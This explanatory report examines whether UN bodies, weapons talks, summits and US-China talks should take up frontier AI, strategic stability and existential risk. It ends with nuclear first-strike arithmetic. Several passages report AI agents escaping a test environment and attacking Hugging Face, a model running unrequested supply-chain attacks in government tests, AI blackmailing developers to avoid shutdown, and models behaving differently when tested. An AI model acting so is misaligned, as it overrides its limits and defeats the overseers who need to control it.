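# Frontier AI, strategic stability and existential risk on the agendas of military and diplomatic forums

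## What is at issue, and which forums discuss it

Governments have discussed artificial intelligence (AI) and security in diplomatic forums for more than a decade, and for most of that time they have talked about weapons. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that when UN member states met in Geneva in June 2026, they spoke mostly about AI that helps to pick targets or advises commanders in conventional war. In September, executives of three AI companies appeared before the UN Security Council. One of them, Dario Amodei of the American developer Anthropic, warned that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" (quoted in The Times of Israel, *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*).

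These are different subjects, though both are called AI and security. Whether the officials who meet about weapons should also discuss the danger Amodei described, or even put it first, depends partly on what the terms mean and partly on what each forum has the power to do.

### AI in a weapon, and AI as a source of power

A tactical application is the use of AI for a particular military task. For example, American forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Private companies build these models, mostly for civilian customers. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, defines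 frontier AI as systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the best models of the day.

A program that recognises tanks in drone footage has one task. Lawyers can ask whether it distinguishes soldiers from civilians, engineers can test it on that task, and a treaty could in principle ban it by description. A single frontier model, by contrast, can summarise contracts for an insurer, look for flaws in a rival's software, help a weapons laboratory with its calculations and write part of the code for its own successor. A state whose companies have much better models than its rival's may therefore gain in intelligence work, cyber operations, weapons research and economic output at the same time, before anyone has put AI into a weapon. If the models also speed up AI research, the lead may grow.

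How far such a lead would turn into military power is disputed, but governments already speak as if it would. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Bruun and colleagues quote, aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States led China "by a lot" and would stay ahead.

That kind of competition bears on strategic stability, a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for new arms. Crisis stability would weaken if a government believed that a rival's AI could track the mobile missile launchers the government relies on for retaliation, because it would then have a reason to fire the missiles in a crisis before losing them. Arms-race stability concerns peacetime. A government that expects its rival to pull decisively ahead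 in AI within two years has a reason to spend heavily on data centres now and to cut back on safety tests, and the rival has the same reason once it notices.

The two subjects overlap, since a system that tracks launchers is itself a military application. They also overlap when nuclear-armed states use tactical AI against each other. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the fighting with India that May was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another, as Klare (2025) reported in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

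Existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A cyberattack that blacked out a country for a month would be a catastrophe but fall well short of that. A pathogen that someone designed with a model's help might reach that scale if it spread faster than any defence against it. Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Amodei warned the Council about both biological weapons and models that escape control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). An existential risk need not involve loss of control, since whoever released the pathogen might have full control of the model, and a loss of control might do little harm.

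A small case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue described the attack to the Council, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. OpenAI reports in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that it moved to contain the agents once it had traced the attack to them. The agents therefore escaped their limits for a time but could still be corrected.

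How long diplomats have depends on how fast AI capability grows. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. In March 2026 METR lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot measure reliably beyond 16 hours. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on simulated cyber tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In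 29.2% of runs the model, without being asked, completed an attack through the software supply chain on targets outside the scope of its task, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, The Next Web, September 2026).

### How the forums decide

Autonomous weapons have had a forum for longer than any other part of the subject. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty, assigned them to a group of governmental experts, which has worked on them since 2017. The group and the convention's conferences decide by consensus. Nobody has to vote in favour of a text, but any one of the 128 parties can block it by objecting, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains.

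Not all defenders of the consensus rule are obstructive. Many states regard it as a protection for their national security, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, and several major military powers want autonomous weapons to stay in the convention for that reason. An objection can block discussion of a subject as well as agreement on a result. In 2026 the United States opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes every UN member and also works by consensus. The Commission could then meet only informally, to discuss its own working methods.

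Each of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly has one vote, and none has a veto. A simple majority is usually enough, though the UN Charter requires two thirds on questions it classes as important. The Assembly took up military AI only in 2024, after earlier talks in smaller groups outside the UN, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

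In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI. The vote was 118 to 9, and six of the nine votes against came from nuclear-armed states, including the United States and Russia. Resolutions of this kind do not bind members, so the governments this one most concerns are free to ignore it.

The Assembly has more power over the UN's own bodies. In February 2026 it approved the members of a scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). In November a committee of the Assembly passed a draft on the UN's role in governing non-military AI by a narrower margin, 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee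 approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. A decision of substance needs nine of its fifteen votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it. Calling a meeting is far easier, because the presidency rotates monthly and its holder can arrange a debate on a theme of its choice. The Council's AI meetings have been debates of this kind, and Bruun and colleagues note that the one in 2025 did not aim at any decision. The United States would veto a binding measure on frontier AI as long as it keeps its present position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council in September 2026 that bodies like it should share good practice instead of "establishing a global regulatory scheme".

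At a voluntary summit, the host invites the guests, chooses the theme and leads the drafting, and each government decides whether to endorse the declaration. The Netherlands started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023 to broaden discussion beyond autonomous weapons and include companies. The organisers could leave Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine, but Russia has since called the process "destructive" and described it as the work of a narrow group that wants to impose ready-made solutions. A new host can also change a series' theme. Britain began a separate series on AI safety in 2023, focused on the risks of frontier AI. France, which hosted the 2025 meeting, renamed it the AI Action Summit and shifted the emphasis to the benefits of AI. The first three summits in that series produced only non-binding pledges, as WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*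 notes.

Two governments can talk in private, without anyone else's consent, about matters that neither would raise before 190 others. Before Trump received Xi Jinping in September 2026, for example, US and Chinese officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents grave enough to affect national security. Either side can also walk away, and other states have no say in what the two agree.

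Scientists, former officials and company staff also meet, though they cannot commit their governments. Diplomats call these meetings "track two", or "track 1.5" when serving officials attend in a private capacity. The best-known precedent is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957. Participants in these meetings can try out ideas that no delegation has instructions to discuss, but governments consider those ideas only if someone in office takes them up.

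| Forum | Founded | Members | How it decides | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Convention 1981; group at work since 2017 | 128 parties; others may attend | Consensus | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| UN General Assembly | 1945 | 193 states | Majority vote | Military and civilian AI, in separate resolutions |
| UN Security Council | 1945 | 15 states, five with a veto | Nine votes and no veto | International peace and security |
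| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | 2025 | 40 experts; all states and other interested parties | Annual report; chairs' summary | Non-military AI |
| REAIM summits | 2023 | Invited states, companies and researchers | Voluntary endorsement | Military AI |
| AI safety, action and impact summits | 2023 | Invited states, companies and researchers | Voluntary endorsement | Frontier AI at first, a wider agenda from 2025 |
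| US–China talks on AI | Agreed 2023, first held 2024 | Two governments | Agreement of both | Whatever both accept |
| Unofficial expert dialogues | Pugwash 1957; several on AI since | Individuals | No official decisions | Participants' choice |

### What a mandate allows

A mandate is the decision that sets what an intergovernmental body may discuss and what it may produce. The parent body writes it under its own voting rule, so states bargain over the limits of a discussion before it starts. Delegates can still raise topics outside the mandate, but the secretariat has no basis for scheduling a session on them, any government can object that they do not belong, and they are unlikely to reach the final report.

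The expert group on autonomous weapons has a mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and the mandate uses the word "lethal" to describe the systems. Most members want to drop that word because it might exempt weapons that only wound people or wreck property. Bruun and colleagues report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States have insisted on keeping it, arguing that it appears in the mandate and in the group's title.

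Two clauses in General Assembly resolutions set the decisive limits on discussion of frontier AI. One is in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, the December 2024 resolution that opened the military subject, which says it "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". That resolution asked the secretary-general for a report, and a year later the Assembly decided to convene exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 so that states could "further share perspectives" on it, as UNODA quotes the decision. The restriction carried over to the later text. In UNODA's agenda for the thirteen sessions, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), only one question concerns civilian AI models, and it is about cybersecurity.

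The other clause does the reverse. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, says the work of both is "limited to the non-military domain". States adopted the text without a vote, and excluding military matters probably made that easier.

A frontier model does not fit well under either. It falls outside the military talks because a company builds it for civilian customers, but its effect on the balance between two armed rivals is a military question, which the panel and the Dialogue may not discuss. The panel can still examine some risks. Its task is to assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, and nothing in its terms prevents it from examining how people might lose control of a commercial model. Strategic stability is left out most completely, because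 it concerns the effect of a civilian product on a military rivalry. The boundary between civilian and military is also unsettled. One of the first questions on the June agenda was "What is the 'military domain'?"

Neither clause applies to the Security Council. Its subject is international peace and security, which the country holding the monthly presidency can interpret broadly, so company executives could speak there about the survival of humanity. No outside body sets the terms of talks between the United States and China, though each can refuse a topic the other wants.

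## Arguments for and against putting frontier AI on security agendas

The Security Council and the two governments with the leading AI companies can discuss frontier AI whenever they choose, and the General Assembly could rewrite the clauses that keep it out of the military talks. People disagree about whether they should, but they do not fall into two clear camps, since some of the sharpest critics of talk about an AI race also want security officials to take up frontier AI.

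### Reasons to take it up

The simplest argument for putting frontier AI on security agendas is that security forums exist to prevent mass death, and advanced AI might kill everyone. Nobody can show that the chance is negligible, and a harm so large deserves attention even at low odds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that ignoring the danger would be foolish even for someone who considers it probably unfounded. It cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, in which 40% gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) mentions an older survey, in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction, once AI reached human level, at 5%.

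These figures are opinions about something that has never happened. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues, who report both views, reply to Fearon that viruses were once hard to conceive of too, yet biological warfare is a real risk.

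A more practical difficulty is that the size of the harm is a reason for every international body to discuss AI, so it does not establish which forum should act. In September 2026, for example, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned of an existential risk from AI at the Human Rights Council, which cannot bind states, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Supporters of using security forums in particular need to identify knowledge or abilities that only security officials have.

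Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, gave a US Senate subcommittee a reason of that kind in March 2025. He asked what the government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human ones. The implied argument is that a sudden shift of power, or an AI system out of control, would be a security emergency. On this view, security officials should plan for it beforehand because they have the intelligence services, forces and contacts with rivals that a government would need. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) divides the subject into five problems concerning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The problems come from a paper Mitre wrote with Joel Predd.

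Mitre uses the term "wonder weapons" for the problem that AGI might suddenly give a state a decisive capability, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not respond with a cyberattack of its own. "Systemic shifts" would alter the balance of power more broadly. Mitre notes that in military history adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. If armies adopt AGI at scale, hiding might become harder than finding, or many cheap weapons might beat a few precise ones.

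"Empowered nonexperts" are people whom a model coaches step by step towards a dangerous weapon. Mitre grants that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but adds that AI agents may do some of the work. "Artificial entities" are AGI systems autonomous enough to count as actors in world affairs. Such a system might escape confinement, pursue aims its makers never intended and resist being switched off. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did escape, though OpenAI could still contain them. The remaining problem, "instability", comes from the pursuit of AGI, so it could arise even if nobody ever builds AGI.

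Rival governments have a common interest in solving some of these problems. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains if a terrorist learns to write devastating malware or if an AI system escapes everyone's control, and officials could exchange warnings about both without giving up much. With wonder weapons and systemic shifts in power, one side gains at the other's expense. Both sides would like to avoid instability, but the obvious way to do so is to share information they would rather keep secret.

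In the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon argues that AGI will not give a state a wonder weapon that can destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one blow. The attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, unpredictable movements, computers cut off from any network and other means of delivery. He worries more that AGI will put biological, chemical and radiological weapons within reach of individuals and small groups. If he is right, the best subject for talks between rivals is the danger Mitre describes of nonexperts gaining the ability to build such weapons.

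Security officials are not the only people who can respond. Private companies build the technology, and in July OpenAI had to contain its agents. Mitre was also advising one government about its own plans, and part of his advice is competitive. In the recorded version of the testimony, he urges officials to prepare for a loss of control, but also to look for possible routes to a wonder weapon. An official following both instructions has good reason to say little in Geneva. At another event in 2025, Mitre warned that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Secrecy would be an example, because a government that conceals its models' capabilities to keep terrorists from copying them also leaves its rivals uncertain about them.

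Leaders act on what they believe a rival can do, and beliefs about AI are unusually hard to check because satellites that can count missile silos cannot read code in a data centre. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain the power to disarm it has the same reason to strike first, or to race, as one that is right. Forums concerned with stability should therefore deal with such beliefs even if no country ever gains that power. Mitre argues this, as do Rendall and colleagues and Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues. This argument rests on fewer assumptions about the future of AI than the other arguments in favour. The proposal to deter rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects depends on the same beliefs.

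The argument depends on official talk calming these beliefs, but it might spread them instead. Rendall and colleagues observe that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will underrate the danger of losing control of it, but will also see less cause for a preventive war. A forum that persuaded them to take superintelligence seriously would make them more alert to that danger, but would also make them see more cause for such a war. The benefit would then depend on whether the forum also gave them a way to check on one another.

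Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, whose chapters open the collection by Kreps and colleagues, disagree about what would make such checks work. Kreps thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, and that faster progress could steady relations if governments could see information such as published test results and how much computing power is in use. Brundage thinks the danger comes from haste, because competing companies already cut corners on safety. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps acknowledges that a state that discloses this information while its rival conceals it may end up worse off. This risk is a reason to have a forum, since neither state can arrange mutual disclosure by itself.

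The last argument in favour is that negotiations take years while AI capability changes within months, so diplomats who wait for proof of danger will start too late. Expert talks on autonomous weapons are still under way, while the length of tasks that leading models can complete, as measured by METR, grew many times over in little more than a year. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of an expert workshop, concluded that governments must prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years.

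Governments have made little progress toward an agreement on limiting AI. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. A year later no such agreement existed, as The Next Web notes. In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson described two barely controlled races, one among companies and one between superpowers, and found little sign of an arms control agreement between the United States and China (Ferguson, 2026).

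But the slowness of diplomacy also counts against using the existing forums. A group that has spent nine years on weapons is unlikely to write timely rules for models that improve every few months, and under the consensus rule each new subject gives some member another reason to object. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control suits AI, because civilian and military uses are so alike that inspectors would have to examine a country's commercial secrets as well as its military ones. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. The slowness of diplomacy is therefore a better argument for early talks in small groups than for a new agenda item before 128 parties.

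### Reasons to keep it off

Some opponents reject the forecasts. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which it counts as normal even though they transformed societies. It rejects the tendency to treat AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. It uses "normal technology" to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend a way of treating it. A critic who writes as oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, summarises the paper's policy advice as telling governments to prioritise reducing uncertainty and to build resilience against catastrophes. They should also avoid drastic measures that assume superintelligence will be hard to control, because such measures would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

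Applied to security forums, the argument is that security officials should leave the subject alone because AI's effects will arrive gradually, as those of earlier technologies did, and because precautions against superintelligence do damage if superintelligence never comes. *AI is not normal technology*, the version of the essay posted on the forum LessWrong, disputes the first reason. It argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, without making AI like earlier technologies.

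The events of 2026 settle only part of this dispute. They show that models can work alone for many hours and that agents sometimes escape their limits, but not how fast such abilities will change armies and economies or whether superintelligence will follow. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to drastic measures would apply to a ban on superintelligence, but not to discussing frontier AI or to a modest agreement to compare test results or report incidents. Such an agreement would also reduce uncertainty, as they want. Nor does their argument extend to laws against the harms that AI already does, as a review in Jotwell points out.

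Other critics are mainly concerned with those present harms. They argue that attention is scarce and extinction is more gripping than everyday injury, so a forum that takes up extinction will neglect the civilians whom AI endangers now. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema, lists automated weapons among the realities that "dissolve into background noise" when people talk about existential risk. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, likewise urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday".

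Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in 2024 in three online experiments with a total of 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent between groups. Across the experiments, participants rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be.

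Reading the existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent fall in concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read those headlines did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics expect. After a correction for the number of tests, this result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). It was not reproduced in the larger third experiment, where the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, small enough to be chance. Participants generally thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

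Fear of extinction does not generally make people worry less about other risks. Hoes claims only that debate about long-term risks does "not automatically" take attention away from present ones, according to the University of Zurich.

A public survey cannot show how putting frontier AI on the agenda affects diplomats' time. A respondent can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a chair with thirteen sessions has to divide them among topics. Hoes and Gilardi also asked for rankings in the first two experiments, but their conclusion rests on the ratings. Among immediate harms, participants worried most about those such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which people may weigh differently from deaths in war. Participants also read a few headlines once, whereas a delegation follows a subject for years on instructions from its capital. A proper test would compare how a forum divided its time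 before and after it took up frontier AI. The Geneva exchanges of June 2026 cannot provide that test because the resolution behind them excluded civilian AI from the start.

A third group of critics worries that putting frontier AI on security agendas could speed up the race that the forums want to slow. They argue that governments will cut back on safety and share less with rivals if they fear losing a security contest, and that security officials are trained to think in terms of rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, supports the point about safety, warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. Wang had himself presented AI as a contest that January, when he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Donald Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

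The criticism predates the present models. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which cites 2018 work by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned that a race, whether real or merely a story, makes precautions and cooperation less likely. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, has since argued that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. The title of another of his articles, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, sums up his view.

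*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer in 2026, reports that China's most comprehensive plan for AI mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that its government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require. American companies have repeatedly cited China when they wanted lighter rules. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The plan's first line was about a race for global dominance. When it was published, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan had made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails.

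Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded RAND. The article names RAND among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's fear of losing the race. The evidence about China is also limited, because it comes from published plans and visible spending, and a secret programme might appear in neither. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing now, but think it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. Two of them had already expressed that doubt in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

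A forum that took up AGI might also face more persuasive rhetoric about winning the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the case for sacrificing regulation to win the race is strongest, and most speculative, when debate moves from today's models to AGI.

Yet Ó hÉigeartaigh still wants security officials to discuss frontier AI. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a 2025 RUSI commentary, he called for separate talks on the security risks of the most advanced models, because he considers a race to the bottom the most direct path to losing control of AGI. He suggested that countries might begin by cooperating against attacks by criminals and other non-state groups, since China, the United States and Britain all have far more computer systems to protect than any such group. His criticism therefore concerns how governments frame the subject. Officials have much more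 to offer one another when they meet to prevent a loss of control than when they meet to defend a lead.

Small states have a different reason for caution. In talks on autonomous weapons, each of them has a vote, or a veto under the consensus rule, and some can speak as countries where such weapons may one day be used. Few of them host a company that builds frontier models, so if the subject becomes superintelligence, the governments that do will have nearly all the bargaining power and the rest may become mere observers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related complaint, that wealthy parties in the global North have framed existential risk as the most important danger, while misinformation already does damage in countries such as Kenya. Ó hÉigeartaigh's plan gives small states some grounds to worry about losing influence, since it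 starts with Britain and the United States, adds allies with leading positions in AI, and leaves countries such as Singapore to act as go-betweens with China.

However, keeping frontier AI off UN agendas would not give these states more influence. The United States and China would still discuss it without them, and an engineered pathogen would also reach countries with no AI industry. In a UN forum, unlike in talks between two governments, these states can at least speak, vote and insist that the harms they already suffer stay on the agenda. Their votes have limited force, as 118 states found when they demanded human control of nuclear command systems.

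### One agenda or two

On a view between these two camps, tactical and frontier AI can fail for the same reasons. Developers do not fully understand their systems and rush to keep up with competitors, and people under pressure trust a machine's advice too readily. If so, the same remedies may work for both, above all human control, testing and incident reporting. A government could then support work on all three without first deciding whether it believes in superintelligence.

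Incident reporting is the easiest practice to share. According to RAND (2026), disruptive AI incidents may become persistent as agents spread through economic and technical systems. If they do, a warning about a failed agent could be useful to both an army and a bank. Kreps suggests, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that militaries should test AI systems early and prepare procedures for known failures, much as they do with aircraft maintenance records. Testing carries over less well. A program that recognises tanks cannot tell a test from real use, but Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models often can, and sometimes change their behaviour when tested. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence about a frontier model than about a simple one.

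The agendas differ most clearly on human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the meeting mentioned this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he supported the idea because commanders without clear limits might come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. But either country could fully keep this promise and still train a model that alters the balance of power or escapes its developer's control. The officer who approves a strike has no authority over a model that is helping a company build its successor. That same month Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

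The European Union's AI Act leaves the same gap in civilian law. According to The Next Web, its outright bans cover certain uses of AI on people, such as social scoring, but don't limit what a system may be capable of. Türk proposed such a limit when he said that an AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off.

A limit on capability would also leave a gap, because software that picks out people in drone footage would fall far below any threshold meant for frontier models, and an army could still use it to fire on civilians. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded from the Paris summit that governments should keep the subjects apart. He warned in his commentary for RUSI that a summit covering extreme risk, present harms and economic growth together would produce "watered down outputs" on all of them. His advice suits rules better than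 incident reports, which officials working on either subject could use. To check a rule on the use of weapons, inspectors would need to know who approved an attack and on what information. To check a limit on capability, they would need access to the data centres and test results of private companies, most of them in the United States and China.

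## Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is meant to prevent a machine from launching them by itself. But AI could also make nuclear war more likely even if a person gives every order, by changing what that person believes about the chance of an attack and the consequences of attacking first.

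### How AI could make a first strike look better

Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. A government has little reason to attack if enough of its rival's weapons would survive to hit back. Suppose a government in a crisis can either strike or wait. If it strikes, it expects a loss R from the rival's surviving weapons. If it waits, there is a probability p that the rival attacks and causes a loss S; otherwise the crisis passes without loss. The average loss from waiting is therefore p × S. Striking looks better when R is smaller than p × S, that is, when p is greater than R/S. If the government expects weaker retaliation, R falls, and striking looks better at a lower p.

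Let S be 100. If the rival's missiles are hard to find and R is 60, striking looks better only if the government thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If new tracking methods cut R to 20, that threshold falls to 20%, even if the rival has done nothing threatening in the meantime.

AI could lower R by helping to find mobile missile launchers. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and an attacking missile takes half an hour to arrive. If the attacker last saw the launcher two hours before firing, the launcher could be up to 100 kilometres from that spot when the missile lands, which leaves an area of about 31,000 square kilometres. If the attacker sees it at the moment of firing, the radius falls to 20 kilometres and the area to about 1,260 square kilometres. Software that picks launchers out of satellite images within minutes would give an attacker more recent sightings. But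 it can't find launchers that no sensor recorded, and the defender could respond with the decoys and unpredictable movements that Fearon describes.

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radio waves and most light, so hunters rely mainly on sound. AI might pick out a quiet submarine's faint noise in recordings from many underwater microphones. Someone would still have to place enough microphones in the right part of the ocean, and the submarine's navy would try to stop them.

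An attacker must also succeed against nearly every target at once. If it has a 90% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, ten launchers survive on average and the chance of destroying them all is below 3 in 100,000. At 99% per launcher, one survives on average and the chance of destroying them all rises to 37%. In practice the chances are not independent, because a single advance in tracking could expose every launcher, or a good decoy could fool the software everywhere. AI may therefore reduce retaliation long before it could prevent retaliation entirely, and in the calculation above a reduction is enough to lower the threshold.

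Cyberattacks could have the same effect without destroying a missile. Crews can retaliate with surviving weapons only if an order reaches them through the nuclear command, control and communications system. This system consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures a state uses to warn of attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. An attacker who expected to delay the order would expect a smaller R. But a government that finds intruders in its command network during a crisis can't easily tell spying from preparation for a strike, so it raises its own estimate of p.

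Warning systems directly change p. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 1% chance that the rival is about to launch. A monitoring system detects 99% of real preparations, but also raises an alarm in 1% of cases where there are none. When the alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is only 50%, because real preparations are so rare that false alarms are as common as true ones. The leader would still wait if R were 60, but striking would look better if R were 20.

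A better system does not remove this danger altogether. If AI cut the rate of false alarms from 1% to 0.1%, the leader would face a tenth as many. But those that remained would be more convincing, because each alarm would now imply a 91% chance of attack, above even the old threshold of 60%.

Once enemy missiles are in the air, a strike can no longer prevent the attack, and the leader has to decide whether to launch before the country's own weapons are destroyed on the ground. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and less from a submarine near the coast. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Faster analysis could give an officer in his position more time to question a warning. It could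 also lead governments to shorten their procedures, especially if they expect their rivals to do the same, and the officer would then have no more time than before.

Relying too much on a machine's output, which psychologists call automation bias, makes both kinds of warning more dangerous. A leader who hears that the monitoring system is 99% accurate may think its alarm means an attack is 99% likely, when the probability in the example is 50%.

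The calculation leaves out every harm from striking except retaliation, although the striker would also have killed vast numbers of people and might lose its allies. If those harms come to 30, the threshold with R at 20 goes back up to 50%. The calculation also treats R as known. A leader who thinks the tracking will probably work (a 75% chance that R is 10) but that it may have been fooled by decoys (a 25% chance that R is 90) faces an average loss of 30, and may care more about the 90 than about the average. It also allows only striking or waiting, but the government can usually do something else, such as moving its forces or telephoning the rival.

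The example's most serious omission is that p depends on the rival, which is making the same calculation. If each government knows that the other's threshold has fallen, each has more reason to expect an attack, and p rises for both. The economist Thomas Schelling, who did much to found deterrence theory, described this reciprocal fear in 1960. The example therefore shows the direction in which AI could push a crisis, but not how likely any real government is to strike.

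### Language models in simulated crises

Trusting AI advice too much does the most harm when the advice is bad. Several researchers have put language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, in charge of fictional countries or asked them to advise a leader, to see what they would do or recommend.

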